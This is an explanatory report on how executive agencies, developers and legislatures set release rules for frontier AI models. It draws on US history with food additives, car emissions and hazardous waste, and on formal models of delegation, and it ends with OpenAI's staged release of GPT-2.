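# How executive agencies pre-empt or shape legislation on the release of frontier AI models

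## Who can set release rules for frontier AI models, and how

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A release rule determines whether, when and to whom a developer may make such a model available, and which tests must come first. The European Union has put some of these rules into a statute, the AI Act. In the United States, most federal release rules have come from the executive branch and from developers, so they depend on executive discretion, which is the freedom of a president, minister or agency to decide without a statute prescribing the result.

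On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing any mandatory licence to release one. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

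The two actions do not conflict legally. Trump's disclaimer covered only one section of one order, and the order's closing provisions preserved agencies' existing legal authority. Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export-control statute. The episode still raises the main questions about American release rules: how officials set them by discretion, when legislatures set them by statute, and what is lost in oversight when legislatures do.

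### The four parts of a release rule

A complete release rule must specify whom it covers, what the tests measure, who makes a decision based on the results, and what follows from that decision. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield has trained Heron, a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text).

A release rule first has to define which models it covers. Suppose it covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps regulators count to measure training computation. This total is commonly estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens by six, which gives Heron 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the rule would cover it. If Larkfield had stopped training at 30 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the rule would not have applied, though Heron would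 probably have had much the same abilities. Lawmakers can also base the threshold on revenue, development cost or measured capability. Trump's order uses a classified threshold for cyber capability, so Larkfield could learn whether Heron is covered only by asking the government.

The rule might specify an exact test: Heron must not produce working attacks against more than 5% of a fixed set of 200 programs. If Heron succeeds against 14 of them, or 7%, it fails. The rule might instead tell Larkfield to test for serious cyber risk and let its engineers choose the method. They could reasonably choose a test that Heron passes.

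Someone then has to decide what the 14 successes mean for the model's release. A safety committee inside Larkfield might clear the model because all 14 programs were old and unmaintained, while an agency official with the same results might refuse. Much of the dispute over release rules is about who makes this decision, because whoever does can compensate for a badly written test or undermine a good one.

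The last part is the consequence. Larkfield might have to publish a report, wait some weeks, sell only to vetted customers, or keep Heron on its own servers. It might also have to do nothing, in which case the test only provides a measurement. Under the June order, the consequence is mild. A developer that volunteers gives the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model.

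### The instruments, from company policy to statute

Any of these four parts can appear in a document with no legal force. The weakest such document is a company policy, such as a developer's safety framework, which specifies the capabilities that trigger particular tests, safeguards or delays. The developer can change the framework at any time unless a law requires it to follow the text.

A voluntary agreement requires the developer's consent, and the developer can usually leave without penalty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the test results public or cover every frontier developer.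 It identifies a similar gap in the June order, because a major developer can decline to take part.

An executive order is a directive from the president that mainly binds the government's own agencies. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, an order has legal effect only if it rests on Article II of the Constitution or on a statute in which Congress delegates some of its own power. Without one of these, a president cannot order a private company to do anything. Orders are also easy to revoke. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, also from the Congressional Research Service, gives the example of a policy on which George W. Bush revoked Bill Clinton's order in February 2001 and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Similarly, Joe Biden signed a broad AI order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.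 Congress can override an order too, but only where the president acted on powers that Congress had delegated, according to the National Constitution Center. It can also endorse an order by copying its text into a statute.

The government can also set terms as a customer, through procurement conditions. A department can refuse to buy from a developer that won't accept its terms, and a developer that doesn't want the business can ignore them. The government can still apply heavy pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Rozenshtein considers the label legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

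Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law or its advice on how to comply. It is not formally binding, but companies tend to follow it when it comes from the office that would bring a case against them.

An agency rule binds everyone in the class it describes, but the agency can issue one only if the legislature has given it the authority. In the ordinary federal procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposal, invites objections, and answers the serious ones in the final text. A court can strike the rule down if the agency skipped a step or reasoned badly. A new administration can also move to undo it. Biden's Commerce Department placed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under export control in its AI Diffusion Rule, and Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

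Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), the general federal provisions on rulemaking and judicial review do not apply, with two exceptions, to export control functions exercised under the 2018 export statute. This exemption is much of the reason Commerce can issue an order to a single company quickly. In June, Commerce used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. It had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public restriction. The June letter went out without review by other agencies, and the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the restriction 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude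 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

It is much less clear who can challenge such a letter than who can challenge a rule. The recipient is the obvious plaintiff, but it may prefer to negotiate with an agency whose goodwill it needs. On 23 June a different company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the Anthropic letter. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes Legion's argument that using a model over the internet is not exporting it. A company that did not receive the letter would normally have to show first that the letter had injured it.

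A statute outranks all of these. Congress can write the threshold or test into the statute, so that only Congress can change it, or delegate the details to an agency. It can also create, narrow or abolish the agency powers that the lower instruments depend on. State legislatures can pass statutes for their own states, within the limits of federal law.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | How fast it can change | Whom it binds | Who can challenge it |
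|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | In a day | The developer, as long as it chooses | Usually nobody in court; staff, customers and investors can object |
| Voluntary agreement | A developer and an agency | As soon as either side leaves | In practice neither side | Hardly anyone, since it seldom creates a duty |
| Executive order | The president | In a day | Federal agencies; companies only where the president has power over them | People or companies it injures |
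| Procurement condition | A department that buys | Days to months | Companies that want the contract | The supplier that loses business |
| Agency guidance | An agency | Days to months | Nobody, formally | Often nobody until the agency enforces its reading |
| Agency rule | An agency with delegated power | Usually a year or more; faster in export control | Everyone in the class | Affected companies and groups; narrower grounds in export control |
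| Order to a single company | An agency with delegated power | Hours to impose; 18 days to lift in June 2026 | The company it names | That company; others only if they can show injury |
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Usually years | Everyone within its terms, agencies included | Affected parties, mainly on constitutional grounds |

The ranking is rough. An order to one company can stop a release immediately, which guidance cannot do, but it does not bind the company's competitors. Executive orders vary the most in force because they depend on the legal authority behind them.

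### Pre-empting legislation and federal preemption

Pre-empting legislation here means acting before the legislature does, so that a statute seems unnecessary or starts from what officials have already done. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the controls to them. Five months later, before the bill had become law, Commerce claimed much the same authority by letter.

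Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) treats the intent of Congress as the ultimate test. When Congress states that intent outright, the preemption is called express. Otherwise courts infer it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides the inferred cases into field preemption and conflict preemption. In the Heron example, field preemption would displace a state licence for the model if Congress had built a federal licensing scheme so thorough that it left states no room. Conflict preemption covers narrower clashes. It would apply if a state required Larkfield to publish Heron's test results while a federal law required it to keep them secret, because Larkfield could not obey both. It would also apply if a state imposed a 90-day wait that obstructed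 a federal statute meant to get new models quickly to the people who defend hospitals and banks from hackers.

In areas that states have historically regulated, courts presume that state law survives unless Congress had a "clear and manifest purpose" to displace it, as the 2023 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains. An agency rule can also displace state law if Congress has properly delegated the authority to make it, but a voluntary agreement cannot, because it creates no federal law for a state law to conflict with. A president who makes such agreements with developers can therefore persuade Congress that it need not act, while all fifty states remain free to legislate.

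### Rules and standards

Whoever writes a release rule must also decide how much to specify in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, drew the distinction that lawyers still use. A rule gets its content before anyone acts, as with a ban on releasing any model that breaks more than 5% of the programs. A standard, such as a ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, gets its content afterwards, when an official or judge applies it to what someone did. Kaplow treated length as a separate question, so a 300-page testing protocol and a single numerical limit are both rules.

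Rules typically cost more to write, because somebody has to find out in advance what the right number is. Standards typically cost more to apply, both for the developer trying to guess what "unreasonable" means and for the official who later has to decide. It follows that the number of cases matters. If a rule costs W_R to write and A_R to apply each time, and a standard costs W_S and A_S, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases n satisfies

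n > (W_R − W_S) / (A_S − A_R).

In an invented example, the protocol costs $9 million to write and the standard $1 million, while each decision costs $100,000 under the protocol and $500,000 under the standard. The protocol becomes cheaper overall after 20 decisions, which takes about 20 months if six developers each release two covered models a year. By then, however, the protocol may no longer measure anything useful. If officials had to rewrite it from scratch every year, they would never reach 20 decisions and the standard would be cheaper. The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes, such as failing to cover the version of Heron that falls below the threshold at 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

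Kaplow's second point favours rules. People are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A rule with a clear number may therefore affect what Larkfield builds, whereas a vague standard would matter only later, when its lawyers argue over what it means.

For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) mostly favours standards, which it calls principles, at least at first. It recommends that policymakers mandate broad safety principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build up regulators' expertise, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper acknowledges that this approach assumes safety practices are still immature and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them. It also assumes that developers' incentives diverge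 from the public interest, which makes close monitoring essential. Anyone who doubts these assumptions has reason to prefer more rules sooner. The recommendation also gives little support to purely voluntary review, because its principles are mandatory.

A standard also constrains officials more than bare discretion does. If a statute forbids unreasonable risk, a judge can ask whether an official had grounds to find one, and over time court decisions make the phrase somewhat more definite. Rozenshtein criticized the June letter as "standardless". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for this to happen through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". These criteria are themselves a loose standard, and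 a legislature that adopted them would still have to choose which models to cover, which tests to require and whose reading of the results should prevail.

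## 1958 to 2014: when legislatures took discretion away from agencies, and why

Congress has faced these choices before, over food additives, car exhaust and hazardous waste. In each field it eventually wrote a rigid rule (a threshold, deadline, test or ban) into the statute instead of delegating the details to an agency. It later loosened all three rules, one of them only after 38 years.

### Food additives: a ban at any dose

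In the 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided case by case which chemicals could go into food. It allowed the sale of foods containing small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide and known carcinogen. James Delaney, a New York congressman who had chaired a two-year investigation of chemicals in food, wanted to take that discretion away from the agency. He told Congress that the Aramite decision had opened a door to carcinogens that "should be slammed shut and locked". According to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a Ninth Circuit federal appeals court decision on the Delaney clause, scientists supported him by testifying that nobody could yet determine a safe dose of a carcinogen.

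Under the Delaney clause, a proviso in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, no additive counts as safe if appropriate tests find that it causes cancer in people or animals. Officials can still judge whether a test was appropriate and what it found. Once they conclude that the additive causes cancer, they cannot treat it as safe, however small the dose or large the benefit. An equivalent rule for Heron, the invented model, would ban its release after a single working attack, even one against an old and obscure program.

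The FDA opposed the clause. According to the legislative history in the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the agency argued that its own draft bill already barred unsafe additives and did not need to single out cancer. A House committee reported the bill in July 1958 without Delaney's language. Within about two weeks, he had persuaded the committee to add it, and the FDA's parent department had dropped its objection and suggested a narrower wording. Only one member, A. L. Miller of Nebraska, openly opposed the addition, saying it would be "impossible to administer".

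The FDA got its way on pesticide residues by acting first. In 1955 it issued a regulation that made a residue lawful in processed food if it was within the legal limit for the raw crop. The agency later included this rule in its draft bill, and Congress enacted it in the same statute as Delaney's ban. The two provisions conflicted because the limits for raw crops weighed health risks against the need for an adequate food supply, while the ban allowed no such weighing. For example, if the limit for a carcinogenic pesticide on raw tomatoes is 2 parts per million, tomato paste containing 2 parts per million is lawful, but if processing concentrates the residue to 3 parts per million, the Delaney clause makes the paste illegal. The National Research Council thought most members of Congress had probably not noticed the conflict because the amendment was adopted in haste.

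The first major test of the clause came in 1977, after Canadian researchers linked the popular sweetener saccharin to cancer in rats. FDA officials proposed to ban saccharin and said the law left them no choice, as American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* recounts. Congress left the clause unchanged but used the discretion it had denied the agency, passing an 18-month moratorium on the saccharin ban alone. The FDA settled for warnings in shops and on packages, which Congress repealed in 1996 and 2000 respectively.

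The manufacturers and users of obscure pesticides could not count on the same help. In October 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated pesticide residues, listed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as carcinogens. It still allowed them in foods such as raisins, tomato products and cottonseed oil because it considered the risk negligible. The EPA generally defined "negligible" as an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Opponents petitioned the EPA to withdraw the permissions, and it refused.

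In July 1992 the Ninth Circuit set EPA's order aside. EPA had argued that a literal reading could ban a fairly safe pesticide because it concentrated during processing, while sparing a more dangerous one that did not. The judges acknowledged that others also criticized the scheme, but held that the statute's words were clear and that any change was for Congress to make. The Supreme Court left the ruling intact in February 1993, and EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might now face a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who ran EPA when the Ninth Circuit ruled, had warned that farmers could lose low-risk pesticides and switch to more harmful ones.

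Congress changed the rule in August 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The ban on other carcinogenic additives stayed in force. Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus*, considers the new standard for pesticide decisions perhaps the most significant part of the Act.

For three decades, as Delaney wanted, officials enforced the clause literally and manufacturers knew what it required. Its effect on pesticides was much narrower than its reputation suggested. The advocacy group EWG estimated in *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* that the clause applied to perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. If that is right, its defenders and critics were arguing over about 1% of the uses. None of these figures shows how many cancers the ban prevented.

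### Car emissions: numbers and dates

The federal government began working on air pollution in 1955 and at first mostly did research and gave technical assistance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less by 1975. *Milestones*, an EPA chronology, lists the limits per mile as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide from 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides from 1976.

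The same statute let EPA set the national standards for air quality, under procedures that Congress prescribed, but it treated cars differently. Senator John Cooper, a Kentucky Republican on the committee that wrote the bill, explained why in an interview that a colleague put in the Congressional Record. Cars were the biggest source of pollution, he said, and without fixed standards Congress would not get the maximum effort. Congress mainly distrusted the car industry. EPA had opened only weeks before President Nixon signed the act, so it had no record of failure.

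Carmakers objected that they could not develop the technology in time. The only relief the statute offered was a one-year postponement, which EPA could grant if the technology was unavailable despite good-faith efforts. William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first administrator, refused to grant it. In February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, a federal appeals court sent the decision back to EPA because the agency had not adequately supported its prediction that the technology would be ready. Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year and set interim standards, as *Time* reported that spring.

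In 1973 General Motors said it could not possibly install catalysts, devices that clean the exhaust, in its 1975 models. Two years later it had them in 85% of its cars, according to an article reprinted in the 1975 Congressional Record. This is good evidence that a statutory deadline can force a company to do what it has called impossible. But General Motors did it under the interim standards, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether Congress had picked the right numbers.

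Congress and EPA repeatedly postponed the limits. In late 1973, during the energy crisis, senators debated whether to lengthen a proposed one-year extension to two years, according to the Congressional Record. A 1974 statute let EPA grant a further year, and EPA administrator Russell Train did so for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in March 1975. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Congress restored the 0.4 limit only in the 1990 amendments, for cars sold from the mid-1990s, about 18 years after the original date. EPA could postpone the limits only by a year at a time and only as far as Congress had allowed, so carmakers had to win the longer delays in open debate in Congress.

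### Hazardous waste: statutory hammers

Neither of these statutes solved the problem of an agency that fails to write the rules. Congress met this problem with the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which required EPA to regulate hazardous waste from its creation to its disposal and gave it 18 months to issue the main regulations. For many of the standards, the act's only substantive instruction was to protect human health and the environment. EPA issued its first meaningful regulations in 1980, and only under a court order (Corwin 1992, *Congressional Limits on Agency Discretion*).

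Corwin attributes the early delay to thin funding under President Carter and to scientific uncertainty. Under President Reagan, Congress began to suspect that EPA did not want to regulate. The agency rescinded or deferred several of the waste rules, and courts overturned the most prominent of these decisions. By mid-1983 it had issued a final permit to just one landfill. By then its administrator, Anne Burford, had resigned amid charges that the agency had made favourable deals with polluters and timed clean-ups for political gain. Conner (1984), in *Congress in 1984*, described the attitude on Capitol Hill as "profound distrust".

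The problem also looked bigger than it had in 1976. Estimates of the waste the country produced each year rose from at most 41 million metric tons to more than 250 million, and studies found that even modern landfill liners leaked. Many Americans had watched the evacuations of Love Canal in New York and Times Beach in Missouri, where toxic chemicals had contaminated whole neighbourhoods.

Congress responded with the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which Reagan signed in November 1984. They contained 76 deadlines, eight of which came with a statutory hammer, a severe default that takes effect automatically if the agency misses the date. Rosbe and Gulley (1984), in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, explain how the main hammers worked.

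| What EPA had to regulate | Deadline | What applied automatically if EPA missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses producing 100 to 1,000 kg of hazardous waste a month | March 1986 | Tracking forms, approved disposal sites, reports and three years of records, all specified in the statute |
| Land disposal of solvents and dioxin wastes | November 1986 | A ban |
| Land disposal of a list of other wastes, such as liquids high in cyanide or lead | July 1987 | A ban |
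| Land disposal of the first and second thirds of the remaining listed wastes | August 1988 and June 1989 | Landfills and waste ponds allowed only at sites meeting new technical standards, and only if the producer certified that it had no practical alternative |
| Land disposal of all remaining listed wastes | May 1990 | A ban |

When an agency misses an ordinary deadline, nothing changes, so companies that dislike regulation gain from the delay. Under a hammer, as Rosbe and Gulley observed, industry had to urge EPA to act in time, because the statutory default could be worse than any rule the agency was likely to write. Congress also let EPA suspend a land-disposal ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, and give an individual company an extra year, renewable once, if the company had a binding contract to build that capacity.

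The provision on small businesses replaced a promise that EPA had failed to keep. The agency had exempted anyone producing less than 1,000 kg of hazardous waste a month, and had promised to lower this threshold to 100 kg within two to five years. Congress wrote the 100 kg threshold into the statute, which brought in more than 130,000 businesses on top of the roughly 60,000 already registered.

Hammers seem to have worked well at making EPA act. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) reports that 66 of the 76 deadlines had passed by April 1988, and that EPA had finished three of the four tasks with hammers but only 24 of the 62 without. Corwin, writing four years later, found that EPA had met all eight hammer deadlines, though EPA and GAO disagreed about whether one had been late. He says the threat of a hammer also helped EPA meet them by protecting the programme's budget and by getting companies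 to hand over data on waste treatment that EPA could not otherwise have collected so fast.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because Congress attached hammers to the tasks it cared about most, and EPA would probably have put those first anyway. Eight deadlines is also a small number. But EPA's waste office took an average of 777 days to complete a major rule, compared with more than 1,470 for its air and water offices, which suggests that the deadlines as a whole made a difference.

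In Corwin's view, Congress got this speed by accepting worse rules. In 1986 EPA proposed to let companies bury untreated waste if any leakage would stay below harmful concentrations. It also wanted to check whether treating a waste could be riskier than burying it. Eleven members of Congress objected that the statute required "no migration" of hazardous substances, and EPA gave up most of the plan. GAO also noted that work without a statutory deadline had suffered. About 2,500 facilities might need cleanup, and EPA had no goals for that work.

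In *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, the EPA lawyers Mugdan and Adler found a smaller drafting failure. They concluded that Congress had chosen to act "as its own regulatory agency" and had made the kind of mistake agencies make. Its new rules for small businesses let some of them store waste on site for six to nine months, although the old regulations had required them to ship it within about four months. Congress loosened part of the scheme with the Land Disposal Program Flexibility Act of 1996, which gave regulatory flexibility for certain wastes, according to EPA's *History of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)*.

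### Why legislators write the details themselves

Congress has easier ways to influence an agency than writing its regulations, but Corwin points out that most of them can only slow an agency down. Cutting a budget or adding procedures won't make a reluctant agency write a rule. Congress also lost one of its tools in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*. The veto had let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without sending a bill to the president. A year later, in *Chevron*, the Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Vague wording therefore favored the executive until the Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024.

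*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, is the classic account of the less demanding tools. They argue that legislators can steer an agency without knowing the right answer, by deciding who must hear about a proposal, who may object and who has to prove what. Affected groups then watch the agency and complain when it departs from what the legislators want. The article's evidence consists of examples, and one of the best concerns the burden of proof. A drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas under the chemicals law of 1976 EPA had to prove that a substance was dangerous before restricting it. Few drugs reached the market each year, and EPA restricted hardly any chemicals. Either procedure could govern the release of an AI model, with similarly different results. The theory does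 less to explain 1984, when Congress had plenty of warning that EPA was departing from what it wanted but had no procedure that would make the agency act.

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, ask when Congress does the work itself. They compare it to a manufacturer deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Making policy in committee takes time and expertise that members may lack, while buying it from an agency risks getting something the members did not want. To test this, they coded 257 major laws from the decades after the Second World War. Their measure of discretion starts with the share of a law's provisions that delegate power, and reduces it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contains, such as deadlines, reporting duties and public hearings. If 40 of a law's 100 provisions delegate power and the law uses 7 of the 14 constraints, its score is

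0.40 × (1 − 7/14) = 0.20.

They found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Congress also delegated more in technical fields such as defence than in taxation, where members had the knowledge and the desire to write the details themselves.

Legislatures need time and skill, as well as the desire, to write detailed laws, according to Huber and Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They studied laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, in the American states, and labour laws in 19 parliamentary democracies, using the length of a statute as a sign of how much it constrained officials. In the states, conflict between the legislature and the executive led to longer statutes mainly where legislators were well paid, which Huber and Shipan took as a sign of a professional legislature with the capacity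 to draft them. A part-time legislature that distrusted its governor just as much could still leave the details to the governor's agencies.

Both measures can miss a large loss of discretion. The Delaney clause removed all of an agency's discretion over carcinogens in one sentence, which would hardly change a provision count or a page count. The American data on major laws also include only laws that passed, so they can show how Congress writes statutes under divided government, but not how often divided government stops it from passing them.

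### A model of delegation

A simplified version of Epstein and O'Halloran's model shows how expertise and distrust trade off. The numbers are invented for illustration.

The legislature wants an outcome of 0. Unpredictable conditions will shift the result of any policy by an amount x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R. If the legislature fixes the policy in a statute now, the outcome misses its target by x. Treat the cost of a miss as its square, so that large misses count much more than small ones. The average cost of the fixed statute is then

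(1/2R) ∫ x² dx, taken from −R to R, which equals R²/3.

An expert agency sees x before it acts and can cancel it out exactly. However, the agency steers towards its own goal, which differs from the legislature's by a, so delegation always costs a². The legislature should delegate when

a² < R²/3, or |a| < R/√3.

With R = 3, a fixed statute gives the legislature an average loss of 3, so delegation is better only when |a| is below 1.73. Delegating to an agency that differs from the legislature by 1 gives a loss of 1, so the legislature should delegate. If the agency differs by 2, the loss is 4, and the legislature does better with a statute, even though it knows the statute will often be wrong. If conditions become twice as unpredictable and R rises to 6, the cutoff doubles to 3.46, and delegating to the agency that differs by 2 becomes the better choice.

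This fits the Delaney clause fairly well. In 1958 the scientific witnesses did not think a safe dose could be found, so expert officials seemed to have little to adjust. Chemists then learned to detect far smaller traces, and toxicologists identified many more carcinogens, until the fixed rule covered risks its drafters never considered. In 1984 the EPA's goals seemed so different from Congress's that members accepted a crude rule.

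The model treats a, the gap between agency and legislature, as known and constant, although it can change with every election. Suppose the gap is 0.5 under one president and 2.5 under the next. The average gap is 1.5, which is under the cutoff of 1.73, but the average loss is (0.5² + 2.5²)/2 = 3.25, so the statute is slightly better. A legislature may therefore want to bind an agency it currently trusts. The model also leaves out the effort of drafting, the possibility that the agency lacks the expertise, and any option between full discretion and none. Epstein and O'Halloran's own model includes such an option, letting an agency adjust policy only within limits set by the statute.

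A statute's effects can drift over time while its text stays the same, which makes delegation more attractive to legislatures. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2014) use a formal model, not data, to argue that a legislature that needs more than a simple majority to act will often fail to correct this drift. It may then delegate even to an agency that knows no more than the legislature does, because the agency can act.

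The simple model can show the effect if a new, independent shift arrives each year and adds to the earlier ones. With R = 3, the average loss from an uncorrected statute is 3 in the first year, 6 in the second, 9 in the third and so on. The loss from an agency that differs by 3 is 9 every year, so the statute does better for two years, equally well in the third and worse after that. Over the first five years, both losses total 45. In this model, legislators do better to fix the rule if they expect to revise it within five years, and to delegate if they expect it to stand for as long as the Delaney clause did.

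### When someone else acts first

So far the legislature has moved first and the executive has responded. *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (Moe and Howell, 1999) describes how a president can move first by issuing an order alone, often on a debatable reading of existing law, and leave everyone else to respond. To undo the order, opponents in Congress must get a bill through committees and both houses, and will usually need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. The president's allies can stop the bill at any of these stages. The paper reports that from 1973 to 1997, members of Congress tried to overturn only a few dozen of more than 1,000 executive orders, and almost always failed. This count does not measure how much a president can do without Congress stopping it, because many of the orders were routine and presidents presumably avoided orders that Congress would have overturned.

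Companies can also move first. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model an industry that cleans up voluntarily so that citizens will not find it worthwhile to organize and lobby for a law. A version with only a legislature and an industry, again purely as an illustration, needs three numbers. The legislature wants strictness L. Passing a law costs it K in time, votes and favours. The industry has already adopted voluntary strictness s. If the legislature does nothing, it bears a cost of (L − s)², and if it passes the law it gets L and pays K. Voluntary action therefore forestalls the law when

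(L − s)² ≤ K, or s ≥ L − √K.

With L = 10 and K = 9, the industry can stop the law by adopting a strictness of 7. The legislature would prefer 10, but the difference is not worth the effort of passing a law. If K falls to 1, the industry has to adopt 9. At K = 100, the legislature would not act even if the industry did nothing.

An accident can change the answer in two ways. It may lower K, because voters start demanding a law and opponents become less willing to fight it, and it may also raise L. If L goes from 10 to 12 while K stays at 9, the industry has to move from 7 to 9. A president who wants to prevent a statute can make the same calculation and use an executive order or a negotiated agreement to make the rules strict enough.

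Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the American states around 1990. They treated higher membership in conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases faster in states where more people belonged to such groups. Their interpretation is plausible, but customers and neighbours in those states may also have been more demanding, or officials may have enforced the rules more strictly, and either could have produced the same pattern.

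The model assumes that promised strictness is real and lasts. EPA's pledge on small waste producers didn't meet that assumption, because the agency kept its old threshold until Congress lost patience. If an industry promises 7 and delivers 4, the legislature's cost rises from 9 to 36 and a law becomes worthwhile, but the legislature will know this only if somebody is checking. The model also treats an industry as one company. A single firm can ignore the promise and still benefit from the absence of a law, so the voluntary standard may be only as good as the least careful firm's compliance. Finally, the model assumes that a law delivers exactly L, on time, but carmakers didn't meet the 1970 nitrogen oxide limit until the 1990s.

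### Conditions for a rigid rule

The cases and the theories point to five conditions under which a legislature is more likely to replace discretion with fixed rules.

| Condition | Food additives, 1958 | Car emissions, 1970 | Hazardous waste, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Of the FDA, over Aramite | Mainly of carmakers | Of EPA |
| Missed deadlines | No | No | Yes, by about two years on the first rules |
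| Visible incident | The Aramite approval, amid growing fear of cancer | City smog and the first Earth Day | Love Canal and Times Beach |
| Divided government | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Republicans held the Senate |
| Legislative capacity | A two-year House investigation | An expert Senate subcommittee | Experienced committees and technical advisers |

Three cases cannot show that any of these conditions is necessary, especially since Congress acted in all three. There must have been many frightening incidents after which it did nothing. Distrust has the strongest support, because it appears in every case and is the most important factor in the delegation model. Missed deadlines matter mainly as proof that distrust is justified, because legislators can document them without having to win an argument about science.

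A visible incident explains when a law was passed better than it explains what the law contains. Corwin notes that Congress tends to act in response to a prominent crisis, and that a law written in this atmosphere is likely to exaggerate the risk that prompted it. In his account, by 1984 the public feared hazardous waste more than the actual danger warranted.

Divided government is the hardest of the five to interpret. It gave Congress a reason to bind the executive in all three cases, but different parties controlled the presidency and at least one house in 26 of the 38 years from 1955 to 1993, so three years picked at random from that period would have about a one in three chance of all being divided. Divided government also gives the president a reason to veto the bill. In the two models, it increases both a and K, so if the midterm elections of November 2026 produce divided government,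 Congress could become more eager to bind the executive on AI but less able to do it.

Each time, Congress had the technical capacity to write detailed law. The 1984 amendments listed individual wastes by code number and specified how permeable the clay under a landfill could be. Members could legislate in this much detail partly because the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own scientific advisory office, had studied how much waste there was and how landfills leaked. Congress stopped funding that office in 1995.

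## 2019 to January 2025: company policies, voluntary commitments and the first executive order

In 2019, when the release of language models first became an issue, no American statute covered the models and no agency had taken responsibility for release decisions. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, made the first prominent decision on its own.

### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many topics. The company released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped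 to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

In May, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a staged release, MIT Technology Review reported. It would publish larger versions at intervals, study how people used each one, and share the largest with selected researchers in the meantime. Before each step, it considered how easily people could use the model, how soon others would replicate it, whether anyone was misusing it, and how much demand existed for good uses. It set no numerical threshold, so no particular finding would have stopped the next release.

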